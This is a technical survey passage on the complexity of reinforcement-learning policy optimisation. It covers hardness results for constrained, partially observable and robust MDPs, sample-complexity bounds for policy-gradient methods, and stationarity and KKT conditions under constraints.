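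In general, the lowest cost in this MDP is a constant times (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². Deciding whether some policy meets a given target cost is therefore at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. SQRT-SUM is difficult to solve numerically because two such sums can agree to a very large number of digits. Researchers conjecture that it can be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has shown that it is even in NP. A proof that the blind policy problem is in NP would show that SQRT-SUM is too.

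Whether a blind policy can meet a target cost can be written as a system of polynomial inequalities. This puts an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, because such systems are solvable in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

Some blind problems are easy despite being nonconvex. Suppose that, under every action, moving from s to s′ is as likely as moving from s′ to s, and that the costs are a negative multiple of the starting probabilities. Vlassis and colleagues prove that the cost is then concave in π. A concave function on this set takes its minimum at a corner, and the corners are the policies that repeat one action forever, so with k actions the agent needs to try only k policies.

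### What the agent can observe and remember

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives a signal that may not identify the state. The table below lists the known complexity for different limits on observation, memory and randomisation. The results for finite horizons come from *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026), and those for blind and memoryless policies that stay the same over time come from Vlassis and colleagues.

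| What the agent sees | Policies allowed | Difficulty of finding the best one |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Any randomised table, with constraints | Polynomial time |
| The state | Deterministic tables, with constraints | NP-hard |
| Nothing | One action forever | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | One distribution over actions | NP-hard, in PSPACE, SQRT-SUM-hard |
| Nothing | A planned sequence of actions, finite horizon | NP-complete |
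| A partial signal | Deterministic, using the latest signal only | NP-complete |
| A partial signal | Randomised, using the latest signal only | NP-hard, in PSPACE, SQRT-SUM-hard |
| A partial signal | Any use of the history, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| A partial signal | Any use of the history, infinite discounted horizon | Undecidable |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Limiting the agent's memory makes the problem decidable, because the search no longer covers infinitely long histories, but the problem usually remains NP-hard. The memory limit can itself make the problem hard. According to Vlassis and colleagues, finding the best deterministic controller of limited size is NP-hard even when the agent sees the state.

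Finding the best policy can be NP-hard even when the agent occasionally sees the true state. Bovy and colleagues consider an agent that sees the state with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise sees nothing. They take an MDP that is known to be hard for a blind agent and reveal the state with probability 1/2 at each step. With positive probability the agent never sees the state, so an optimal policy must include an optimal plan for acting blind, and finding that plan is NP-hard. For richer signals, they use the same argument to prove PSPACE-hardness.

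### Forbidding randomisation

The table shows that allowing randomisation makes the constrained problem easy when the agent fully observes the state, but makes an easy problem hard when the agent is blind. An agent that sees the state and can randomise has a convex set of occupancy measures to choose from, and banning randomisation leaves only isolated points of that set. A blind deterministic agent has only k policies to compare, but allowing it to randomise gives it a continuum of policies on which the cost is nonconvex.

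Feinberg proved in 2000 that finding the best deterministic policy in a constrained discounted MDP is NP-hard. A knapsack problem shows why. The agent starts in one of three states, each with probability 1/3, and decides once whether to take the item there. The items have costs 5, 4 and 3 and rewards 9, 6 and 4. The expected cost may not exceed 7/3, so the items a deterministic policy takes can have a total cost of at most 7.

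A deterministic agent has to choose whole items, so its best choice is the items with costs 4 and 3, for a total reward of 10. A randomised agent can take the first item always and the second item half the time, which also uses the budget of 7 but earns 9 + 3 = 12. It finds its policy by sorting the items by reward per unit of cost and filling the budget from the top. The deterministic agent faces the general knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

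Banning randomisation makes the problem NP-hard, even though an optimal policy needs very little of it. A linear programme has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than constraints, so a CMDP has an optimal policy that randomises in at most as many states as there are cost limits. With one limit, allowing the agent to randomise in a single state is enough to make the problem solvable in polynomial time.

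### Several agents with separate views

When a team of agents acts on separate observations, the problem is a decentralised POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) relies on this result. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, even if P = NP.

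In Ying and colleagues' network, each agent sees only the states of agents within κ links, and the blind MDP fits into this setting. One agent picks vertices, and its state never changes. A second agent, more than κ links away, makes no choices. Its state records the last two picks, so the collision cost depends only on that state. The first agent cannot see it and therefore picks blind. Ying and colleagues also assume that agents influence one another less the farther apart they are, and this construction meets their condition when γ is below 1/2. Their claim of NP-hardness therefore holds even for cumulative rewards, but the hardness comes from the agents' limited view rather than from a nonconcave return.

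DeWeese and Qu nevertheless report a positive result for such teams and other restricted classes. An ordinary policy gradient measures the effect of changing one action and then returning to the current policy. Their method draws a deterministic policy at random and follows it for k steps, so the gradient reflects several coordinated changes. They prove that the result approaches the best deterministic policy exponentially fast in k, and that the optimisation error falls in proportion to 1/T after T iterations.

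This is compatible with NP-hardness because the guarantee covers only the number of iterations, not the work in each one. The method optimises over all probability distributions on the permitted deterministic policies. Even a problem of moderate size has too many of these policies to store a distribution over them as a table. For example, an agent with 30 possible observations and two actions has 2³⁰ deterministic policies, which is more than a billion.

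### Coming close to the best policy

Some NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently. For the knapsack problem, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any chosen percentage error. Approximation is much harder under partial observation. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (Chattopadhyay and Ray, 2009) reproduces a table of earlier results on this. Over a finite horizon, a fast algorithm guaranteed to come reasonably close to the optimum would imply P = NP for policies that use only the current information, with or without the time. For policies that use the whole history, it would imply P = PSPACE. Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can provide this guarantee for time-dependent policies.

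Vlassis and colleagues note that the results of this kind they knew of, by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), cover only deterministic controllers. They leave open the question of approximation by stochastic controllers, but their own reduction partly answers it. The uniform policy on their MDPs has a cost of 4/(nγ), which tends to zero as the graph grows, so coming within a fixed distance of the optimum is trivial on these MDPs.

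For each fixed γ, however, there is some percentage error that no efficient algorithm can guarantee for blind policies, unless P = NP. This follows from the NP-hardness of finding an independent set within a certain constant factor of the largest one, even in cubic graphs. The weight-shifting moves in the proof of the Motzkin–Straus identity turn a blind policy of nearly minimal cost into an independent set of nearly maximal size.

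The linear programme is polynomial in the number of states, but large problems need function approximation, where states are described by features and the aim is an algorithm polynomial in the number of features. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) studies this setting, assuming that the action values Q(s, a) of every policy in a given class are linear in known features. Even under this assumption, finding a policy within 0.05 of the optimum is NP-hard for a class of greedy policies. For softmax policies, the paper proves a similar hardness result under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

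### Uncertain models and single runs

In an ordinary CMDP, the reward and all the costs depend on the same occupancy measure. This is no longer true if a policy has to be safe in several possible environments. For example, a robot may have to stay within its limits on both dry and icy ground, and the same policy has a different occupancy measure on each surface. Requiring both measures to come from one policy sets ratios of unknowns equal to each other, as tying two states together did, so the constraints are no longer linear.

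Bovy and colleagues study whether some policy earns at least a given reward in every environment on a finite list. This is a feasibility problem with one constraint per environment. Over a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete for policies that use the history, even if the agent sees the state. They show that for policies that use only the state and the time, it is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The complexity class for that problem lies between NP and PSPACE.

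*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers policies that must do well under the worst of finitely many transition models. For every discount factor γ, even finding a policy within ε of the best is NP-hard for any ε below 0.5γ³/(1 − γ), which is about 3.6 when γ = 0.9. A computer can evaluate a given policy efficiently by trying each model in turn, so evaluation is not what makes the problem hard. With robust constraints, deciding whether any feasible policy exists is NP-hard even if the worst case can vary independently for each state and action. The paper uses these results to refute an earlier claim that a subgradient method finds near-optimal policies in polynomially many steps.

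*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for both deterministic and randomised policies. For randomised policies, it also finds strict local minimisers, so gradient methods that are sure to reach the optimum in an ordinary MDP can fail in a simple robust one.

Finding the best policy can also be hard when the objective depends on individual runs. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, give the example of an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. If its policy depends only on its position, it has to choose a room at random each time it passes the middle, and half the time it explores the same room twice. Its visits are even when averaged over many runs, but an agent with memory covers both rooms every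 time. Maximising the evenness of the average visits is tractable in the tabular case, but Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for the expected evenness of a single run is NP-hard. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) proves hardness for single-run objectives more generally, even when the agent minimises a smooth, convex function of its visit frequencies.

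## Why can an approximate stationary point be found when an optimum cannot?

An algorithm can show that a policy is stationary from the gradient at that policy alone, but to show that it is optimal, the algorithm must rule out every other policy, however different. Stationary points can therefore be easy to find even when finding an optimum is NP-hard. In the reduction by Vlassis and colleagues, the uniform blind policy is an exact stationary point for every cubic graph, because all its actions are equally likely to collide with the next draw. An algorithm can output this policy without reading the graph's edges, so finding it gives no information about the largest independent set.

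For other smooth returns, gradient ascent finds an approximate stationary point, and a short calculation bounds in advance the number of steps it needs. The calculation is simplest without cost constraints.

### Two measures of stationarity

If θ can take any value, the obvious measure of stationarity is the gradient norm ‖∇F(θ)‖, and θ is approximately stationary if this norm is at most a small number ε. Some papers bound the squared norm by ε instead, so the same result can appear as ε⁻² steps in one paper and ε⁻¹ in another.

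If θ must stay in a convex set Θ, the gradient can be large even at the optimum, so a better measure is the largest first-order gain,

max ∇F(θ) · d, over moves d of length at most 1 with θ + d in Θ.

When every move is permitted, the best move d points along the gradient, and the gain equals the gradient norm. In the one-state example without its cost limit, the gradient is 1 everywhere, but the gain is 0 at θ = 1 because θ cannot increase. At θ = 0.9, the gain is 0.1 because θ can increase by at most 0.1.

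*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) uses a projected gradient. To compute it, take a step of size η from θ along the gradient, go to the nearest point of Θ, and divide the net move from θ by η. The projected gradient is zero at the same points as the gain, but the two can differ elsewhere. At θ = 0.9 the projected gradient is 0.2 for η = 0.5 and 1 for η = 0.05, because the shorter step doesn't reach the edge of Θ.

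### The ascent guarantee

The guarantee requires the gradient to be L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving θ by a distance s changes the gradient by at most Ls. Let F* be the highest possible return (or the least upper bound, if no θ attains it), and let gradient ascent use the step size 1/L.

1. Write g for the gradient norm at the current point. The step goes straight uphill and has length g/L.
2. The slope along the step starts at g. After a distance s it is still at least g − Ls, so it doesn't become negative before the end of the step.
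3. The return therefore rises by at least the area of a triangle with height g and base g/L, which is g²/(2L).
4. Over T steps, the rises add up to at most F* − F(θ₀). The squared norms therefore add up to at most 2L(F* − F(θ₀)), and the smallest of them is no larger than their average:

smallest ‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(F* − F(θ₀))/T.

With L = 100, a return gap of 10 and a target norm of 0.1, this gives T = 2 · 100 · 10/0.01 = 200,000 steps. While the norm is above 0.1, each step raises the return by at least 0.00005. The return can rise by only 10 in total, so there can be at most 200,000 such steps.

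The proof doesn't use concavity, and the bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of parameters. It holds for the iterate with the smallest gradient norm, which may not be the last one. With exact gradients, the algorithm can stop as soon as the norm reaches the target. For a convex set Θ, the same bound holds for the projected gradient with η = 1/L.

For policies, L depends on the discount factor and on the score ∇ log π, which also appears in the policy gradient theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the score has length at most C and changes with θ at a rate of at most S, Cesani and colleagues obtain L = (C² + S)/(1 − γ)². With C² = S = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, L is 100 and the return gap is at most 10, as in the calculation above. With γ = 0.99, L is 10,000 and the gap can be 100, so the guarantee requires 200 million steps.

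These numbers also depend on how carefully one estimates L. An earlier formula, from Zhang, Koppel and colleagues' *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019), has a term in 1/(1 − γ)³. For the same policy with γ = 0.9, it gives L = 1,000, which makes the step size ten times smaller and the guarantee 2 million steps.

A small gradient doesn't imply a good return. In the two-action softmax example, the gradient at θ = −4 is below the target of 0.1, so an algorithm that starts there can stop immediately with a return of 0.02, although the best return is close to 1. This function has no exact stationary point because its slope is positive everywhere.

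A similar problem can arise when the optimum is the only exact stationary point. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) discusses one example, the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function. Methods that choose each step by searching along a line need exponentially many steps to come within ε of its optimal value. This is consistent with the ascent guarantee, because the function has points where the gradient norm is below ε but the value is much further than ε from the optimum.

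### Searching for the global optimum

Suppose θ consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing each range into ten parts gives 10¹⁰ cells. Let F be zero everywhere except for a smooth peak inside one cell. A query in any other cell returns a value and slope of zero, which rules out only that cell. In the worst case, an algorithm must query almost all ten billion cells to find the peak, and each further parameter multiplies the number of cells by ten. Gradient ascent stops at its first query outside the peak's cell, because every point there is stationary.

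Nemirovski and Yudin made this argument precise in *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983). As Carmon and colleagues report, they proved that the number of queries needed to come within ε of the optimum grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if each query returns several orders of derivatives. The result concerns black-box search over smooth functions. The bound doesn't apply to an agent that knows its MDP, because that agent has more information than a black-box algorithm.

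### How far the guarantee can improve

For smooth functions in general, gradient ascent is optimal up to a constant factor. Carmon and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a function with an L-Lipschitz gradient on which it needs at least a constant times L(F* − F(θ₀))/ε² queries. This holds even for algorithms that use randomness and derivatives of every order. Each of their hard functions has a chain structure, so each query reveals at most one new direction in which to move, and the gradient norm stays above ε until the algorithm has found all of them.

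A long chain needs many parameters. Carmon and colleagues use 1 + 2T parameters to force a deterministic algorithm to make T queries, so a bound of 100,000 queries requires about 200,000 parameters. Many neural networks have more than that. But nobody has shown that these functions arise as the return of a policy in an MDP, so policy optimisation could be easier.

Fewer queries are enough when there are few parameters. With one parameter, the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε). *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) proves that with two parameters it grows in proportion to 1/ε.

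Smoother functions also allow faster methods. If the second derivatives are Lipschitz too, a version of Newton's method needs about ε⁻³ᐟ² steps, though each step takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters. The fastest known methods that use only gradients need about ε⁻⁷ᐟ⁴ steps. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) shows that no deterministic gradient-only method can do better than ε⁻¹²ᐟ⁷, or than ε⁻⁸ᐟ⁵ for arbitrarily smooth functions. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, ε⁻² is 10,000, ε⁻⁷ᐟ⁴ is about 3,200 and ε⁻⁸ᐟ⁵ is about 1,600.

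### Learning from sampled gradients

A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its gradients from trajectories. If one trajectory gives an estimate with variance ν², the average over n trajectories has variance ν²/n, so an error of about ε requires about ν²/ε² trajectories per step. Since gradient ascent takes on the order of ε⁻² steps, the total number of trajectories is on the order of ε⁻⁴.

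*Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) gives the leading term as L(F* − F(θ₀))ν²/ε⁴, up to a constant. In the example with 200,000 steps, Cesani and colleagues' formula bounds ν² by 2,000, so the total is on the order of 20 billion trajectories. This is a worst-case bound, and a particular task may need far fewer.

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, prove that ε⁻⁴ is the best possible rate when an algorithm sees only unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance. If the noise also changes smoothly with θ, the lower bound is ε⁻³. Variance reduction reaches this faster rate by reusing trajectories:

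1. From time to time, the agent estimates the gradient from a large batch of trajectories.
2. After each step in between, it runs a few trajectories and uses each of them twice, to estimate the gradient at the new θ and at the previous θ.
3. It adds the difference between these two estimates to its running estimate of the gradient.

The two estimates come from the same trajectory, so much of their noise cancels when θ has moved only a little. But the trajectory came from only one of the two policies. To estimate the gradient of the other, the agent has to multiply by an importance weight, the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. These weights can have infinite variance even for simple policies. If an agent draws its actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and estimates the gradient for a standard deviation of 1.5, the variance is infinite, as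 it is whenever the second standard deviation is at least √2 times the first.

Most analyses assume that the variance of the weights is bounded. Paczolay and colleagues avoid this assumption with the DEF-PG algorithm. Before each of the shared trajectories, the agent flips a coin to decide whether to run the new policy or the previous one. Each weight is the trajectory's probability under one of the policies divided by its average probability under both. The average is at least half of either probability, so no weight exceeds 2.

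The last column of the table sets ε = 0.01 and ignores constants.

| Method | What the analysis assumes about the weights | Rate | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Uses none | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| SVRPG (2018) | Bounded variance | ε⁻¹⁰ᐟ³ | 4.6 million |
| SRVR-PG (2020) | Bounded variance | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Fatkhullin and colleagues' method (2023) | Uses none | ε⁻³·⁵ | 10 million |
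| DEF-PG | Nothing | ε⁻³ | 1 million |

DEF-PG still requires bounded rewards and scores. Softmax policies usually have bounded scores, but policies that draw actions from a normal distribution generally don't. Variance reduction may also help less in practice than the rates suggest, since Paczolay and colleagues describe the gains of earlier methods over REINFORCE as modest.

They also prove lower bounds of ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻³ that match REINFORCE and DEF-PG. The bounds apply to a learner that observes only rewards and scores, in a model where the rewards may depend directly on θ. An ordinary agent also observes its states and actions, so the bounds don't rule out a faster method for it.

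All of these rates depend on bounded noise. In the one-state example, the variance of the gradient estimate is 1/θ − 1, which grows without limit as θ approaches zero. A softmax policy avoids this because its score is bounded. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) shows that the lower bound rises from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻⁶ if the variance may grow with the square of distance.

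### Why the target isn't a local optimum

A local optimum sounds like a modest goal, but even recognising one can be NP-hard. Murty and Kabadi proved this in the same 1987 paper that the literature cites for the hardness of global optimisation. The Motzkin–Straus identity gives a short proof. Take a graph with n vertices and adjacency matrix A, choose a whole number j of at least 2, and let c = 1/(j − ½). Consider maximising

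f(x) = c(x₁ + … + xₙ)² − xᵀ(A + I)x, with every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The gradient at the origin is zero, so the origin is stationary. To decide whether it is also a local maximum, write x as sπ, where s is the sum of the entries and π is a probability distribution. Then

f(x) = s²(c − πᵀ(A + I)π).

By the identity, the smallest possible value of πᵀ(A + I)π is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest independent set. The function f is zero at the origin, and if 1/α is below c, it is positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Since 1/α is below c exactly when α is at least j, the origin is a local maximum exactly when the graph has no independent set of j vertices. An efficient test for local maxima would therefore solve the independent set problem.

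With two unconnected vertices and j = 2, c is 2/3. Raising either variable alone by t lowers f by t²/3, but raising both by t increases f by 2t²/3. With many vertices, an algorithm may have to find the right set of variables to raise together from exponentially many sets.

Finding a local optimum could in principle be easier than testing whether a given point is one. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, cite Murty and Kabadi and later work by Ahmadi and Zhang for the result that finding one is also impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. These results concern general functions, so they don't show that recognising a locally optimal policy is hard in every policy class. They do mean that, without further assumptions, a general-purpose method can't be guaranteed to find a local optimum in polynomial time.

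Papers on policy gradients haven't always distinguished stationary points from optima. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for claiming convergence to locally optimal policies from any starting point when it had proved only convergence to stationary points. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, aim for local optima but prove convergence to Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points, the constrained counterpart of stationary points.

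### Escaping saddle points

Second-order stationary points are an intermediate target. They use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose largest eigenvalue is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. Zhang and colleagues call θ an approximate second-order stationary point if

‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ ε₁ and the largest eigenvalue of ∇²F(θ) is at most ε₂.

The saddle of x₁² − x₂² at the origin fails this test because the gradient is zero but the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 2. A computer can check both conditions efficiently, but they don't guarantee a local maximum. For example, x³ passes the test at x = 0, where its slope and curvature are both zero, but it has no local maximum there. If every saddle point has a direction of strictly upward curvature (the strict saddle property), every exact second-order stationary point is a local maximum.

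Exact gradient ascent can't leave a saddle point once it is there, because the gradient is zero. Sampled gradients can push the policy away, provided that their noise has a component in the upward-curving direction. Zhang and colleagues amplify this noise by taking a larger step at regular intervals. They make two assumptions to ensure that the noise points in every direction:

- All rewards have the same sign and stay away from zero. Otherwise the estimated returns could be zero, and the gradient estimates would have no noise. A designer can meet this condition by adding a constant to every reward, which doesn't change the optimal policies.
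- The Fisher information matrix, the average of the score times its own transpose, is positive definite by a fixed margin for every θ. Every change in θ must then have a noticeable effect on the action probabilities.

Under these and some smoothness assumptions, their method finds a second-order stationary point with high probability in about ε⁻⁹ log(1/ε) steps, where ε₁ = ε and ε₂ is proportional to √ε. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε, but at ε = 0.1 the factor ε⁻⁹ is a billion.

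A tabular softmax policy violates the second of the assumptions that Zhang and colleagues call mild. Adding the same number to all the entries for one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher matrix is zero in that direction. Removing the redundant entry doesn't help, because changing the remaining entries barely affects the policy when it is nearly deterministic.

On a task in which the agent swings up a pendulum, with 30 runs per setting, the method earned a higher return than the version without enlarged steps. Adding 10 to every reward, so that some were positive and others negative, lowered its performance and made it vary more between runs. These results fit the theory, but they come from a single task, and the returns don't show whether saddle points caused the difference.

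*Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of samples needed to about ε⁻³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its method uses Hessian-vector products, which also make importance weights unnecessary. Second-order stationarity therefore needn't require many more samples than first-order stationarity. But a second-order stationary point can still be a poor local optimum, such as the blind policy in the ten-vertex example whose cost is 20 per cent higher than that of the best one.

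### The cost of high precision

The guarantee for gradient ascent is polynomial in 1/ε, but not in the number of digits of precision. Each extra decimal place multiplies the number of steps by 100, so a target norm of 10⁻¹⁰ in the earlier example would take 2 × 10²³ steps. Convex problems can be solved efficiently even to this precision, by algorithms whose running time grows only with the number of digits.

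Fearnley and colleagues give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists for nonconvex functions. They study the search for an approximate KKT point on a bounded domain, where a solution always exists and is easy to check. Problems with these two properties can't be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt. But they may still have no polynomial-time algorithm, and complexity theorists group them by the reason why a solution must exist:

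- In PLS, a solution exists because a sequence of local improvements must end somewhere.
- In PPAD, a solution exists because a directed path that has a start must also have an end.
- CLS, or continuous local search, is a class of problems that belong to both.

Fearnley and colleagues prove that CLS contains every problem that lies in both PLS and PPAD, and that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete, even on the unit square. A fast algorithm for KKT points would therefore be a breakthrough, because given an instance of a hard problem from PLS and another from PPAD, it would solve at least one of them. This hardness appears only when ε is exponentially small, since gradient descent is efficient for larger ε.

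Finding an approximate stationary point is harder without a boundary. Hollender and Zampetakis show that this problem is PLS-complete on an unbounded domain with two or more parameters. With two parameters, an algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε queries on the whole plane but only 1/√ε on a square. A boundary can help because a point on it may be stationary even though the function still improves outside. A table of action probabilities has a bounded domain, whereas softmax entries and network weights are usually unbounded.

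These results, like the other black-box and worst-case ones, apply to smooth functions in general. The return of a tabular policy is a special case, and the linear programme finds its optimum to high precision in polynomial time. For an agent that learns from trajectories, sampling noise limits the precision much earlier. Each further decimal place requires 10,000 times as many trajectories at REINFORCE's rate and 1,000 times as many at DEF-PG's.

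## How is an approximate stationary point defined when there are constraints?

The Lagrangian, which makes it possible to weigh the slope of the return against the slope of the constraint, is

L(θ, μ) = F(θ) + μG(θ).

The multiplier μ is a nonnegative number, and each unit of constraint violation lowers L by μ. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

### The max-min problem

Fix a policy and ask how low L can go as μ ranges over all nonnegative numbers. If G(θ) ≥ 0, the term μG(θ) can't be negative, so the minimum is F(θ), at μ = 0. If G(θ) < 0, raising μ always lowers L further, and the lowest value is −∞. The problem

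maximise over θ the minimum over μ ≥ 0 of L(θ, μ)

therefore has the same solutions as the constrained problem, as long as some policy is feasible. Any feasible policy scores its own return, and any infeasible one scores −∞.

Ying and colleagues and Dai and colleagues start from this form. They then restrict μ to the range from 0 to μ_max, which replaces the infinite penalty with a penalty of μ_max per unit of violation. Other work solves the dual problem, which swaps the order by first maximising over policies and then minimising the result over μ. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the dual problem in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* and assume that the duality gap is zero, meaning that the two orders give the same value.

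### The KKT conditions

Let θ* be a local optimum of the constrained problem in the interior of Θ. If G(θ*) > 0, small enough changes to θ* don't violate the constraint, so the gradient of F must be zero at θ*, as in a problem without constraints.

If G(θ*) = 0, any small move that raises G to first order is permitted, so no such move may also raise F. Two nonzero gradients have an uphill direction in common unless they point in exactly opposite directions: scale both to length 1 and add them, and the sum makes an acute angle with each. At θ*, then, ∇F is either zero or exactly opposite to ∇G. In both cases

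∇F(θ*) + μ∇G(θ*) = 0, with μ = ‖∇F(θ*)‖/‖∇G(θ*)‖.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions cover both cases at once, and also allow for the edges of Θ:

- Stationarity: ∇_θ L(θ*, μ*) · (θ′ − θ*) ≤ 0 for every θ′ in Θ.
- Feasibility: G(θ*) ≥ 0.
- Complementary slackness: μ*G(θ*) = 0.
- Nonnegativity: μ* ≥ 0.

Complementary slackness means that a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

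In the one-state example, L(θ, μ) = θ + μ(0.5 − θ), and its slope in θ is 1 − μ. If μ = 0, the slope is 1 and only θ = 1 is stationary, but that policy is infeasible. So μ must be positive. Complementary slackness then requires θ = 0.5, and stationarity at that point requires μ* = 1. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return increases with the cost limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 raises the best return by 0.01.

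With μ = 1 the Lagrangian is flat, like the penalised objective with w = 1, so every θ from 0 to 1 satisfies the stationarity condition. Only θ = 0.5 also satisfies both feasibility and complementary slackness.

### Optima without a multiplier

The derivation divided by the length of ∇G, so it fails if that gradient is zero at the optimum. Writing the cost limit of the one-state example as G(θ) = (0.5 − θ)³ ≥ 0 leaves the feasible policies and the optimum unchanged. But the slope of the new G is zero at θ = 0.5, so the slope of L there is 1 whatever μ is, and the optimum isn't a KKT point. Just inside the limit, at θ = 0.49, the slope of L is zero if μ is about 3,333, and the required μ grows without bound as θ approaches 0.5.

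A constraint qualification is an assumption that rules out such cases. The most common one in this literature is the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ). It requires a direction in which every constraint that holds with equality strictly improves to first order. For a single constraint, this means that ∇G isn't zero where G = 0. Mestres and colleagues list three situations in which a local optimum must satisfy the KKT conditions:

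- MFCQ holds at that point.
- A constant-rank condition on the constraint gradients holds there.
- The problem is convex and satisfies the Slater condition, meaning that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.

The Slater condition doesn't guarantee that a multiplier exists at the optimum of a nonconvex problem. The cubic constraint satisfies the condition, since G = 0.125 at θ = 0, but has no multiplier at the optimum.

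Work on safe reinforcement learning usually assumes a constraint qualification instead of proving it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes MFCQ at every feasible policy, which ensures that its update direction vanishes at KKT points and nowhere else in the feasible set. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a stronger version that also covers policies near the boundary of the feasible set, because its algorithm relies on a barrier, a term that pushes the policy away from that boundary. Verifying either assumption for a neural network would require knowing the gradients of the constraints at every policy on or near the boundary. Ying et al. and Dai et al. instead assume directly that a stationary pair with a bounded multiplier exists.

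### The ε-FOSP definition

An algorithm that stops after finitely many steps will rarely satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. Ying and colleagues and Dai and colleagues measure how far a pair (θ, μ) is from satisfying them with two numbers. The papers use the letters X and Y for these numbers but assign them the opposite way round, so descriptive names are safer:

policy residual = max ∇_θ L(θ, μ) · (θ′ − θ), over θ′ in Θ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 1

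multiplier residual = −min ∇_μ L(θ, μ) · (μ′ − μ), over μ′ in [0, μ_max]ᴺ with ‖μ′ − μ‖ ≤ 1

Here N is the number of agents, each with one constraint and one multiplier. The pair, with θ in Θ and μ in [0, μ_max]ᴺ, is an ε-FOSP if

(policy residual)² + (multiplier residual)² ≤ ε.

The policy residual is the first-order gain from the previous section, applied to L instead of F. The multiplier residual is the corresponding first-order fall in L from changing μ. Neither can be negative, because staying put is always permitted. (Ying and colleagues leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which makes no difference once the number is squared.)

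The definition comes from game theory. In *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) treat a max-min problem as a game between two players and look for a first-order Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can improve to first order by moving alone. They use the same two residuals but require each one, rather than its square, to be at most ε.

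The definition stops at first order because stronger equilibria may not exist, and a small constrained problem shows how this can happen. An agent chooses between a risky and a safe action twice, taking the risk with the same probability θ each time. It earns 1 only if it takes the risk both times, and each risky action costs 0.5, so F(θ) = θ² and the expected cost is θ. With a cost limit of 0.5, the best policy is θ = 0.5, and its multiplier is 1. But at μ = 1 the Lagrangian is θ² − θ + 0.5, which has its minimum at θ = 0.5, so a test that also checked curvature in θ would reject the constrained optimum. If μ_max is above 2, the only other pair with zero residuals is θ = 0, μ = 0, which is the worst policy. The curvature test would reject that pair too, although the first-order test accepts both.

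### What the multiplier residual measures

With one constraint and one agent, the gradient of L with respect to μ is simply G(θ). If G is negative, L falls as μ rises, and μ can rise by at most 1 before it leaves the unit ball and by at most μ_max − μ before it reaches the cap. If G is positive, L falls as μ falls, and μ can fall by at most 1 or to zero. So

- if G < 0, the multiplier residual is |G| · min(1, μ_max − μ);
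- if G > 0, it is G · min(1, μ).

The first line measures violation, and the second measures failure of complementary slackness. When G = 0, the residual is zero.

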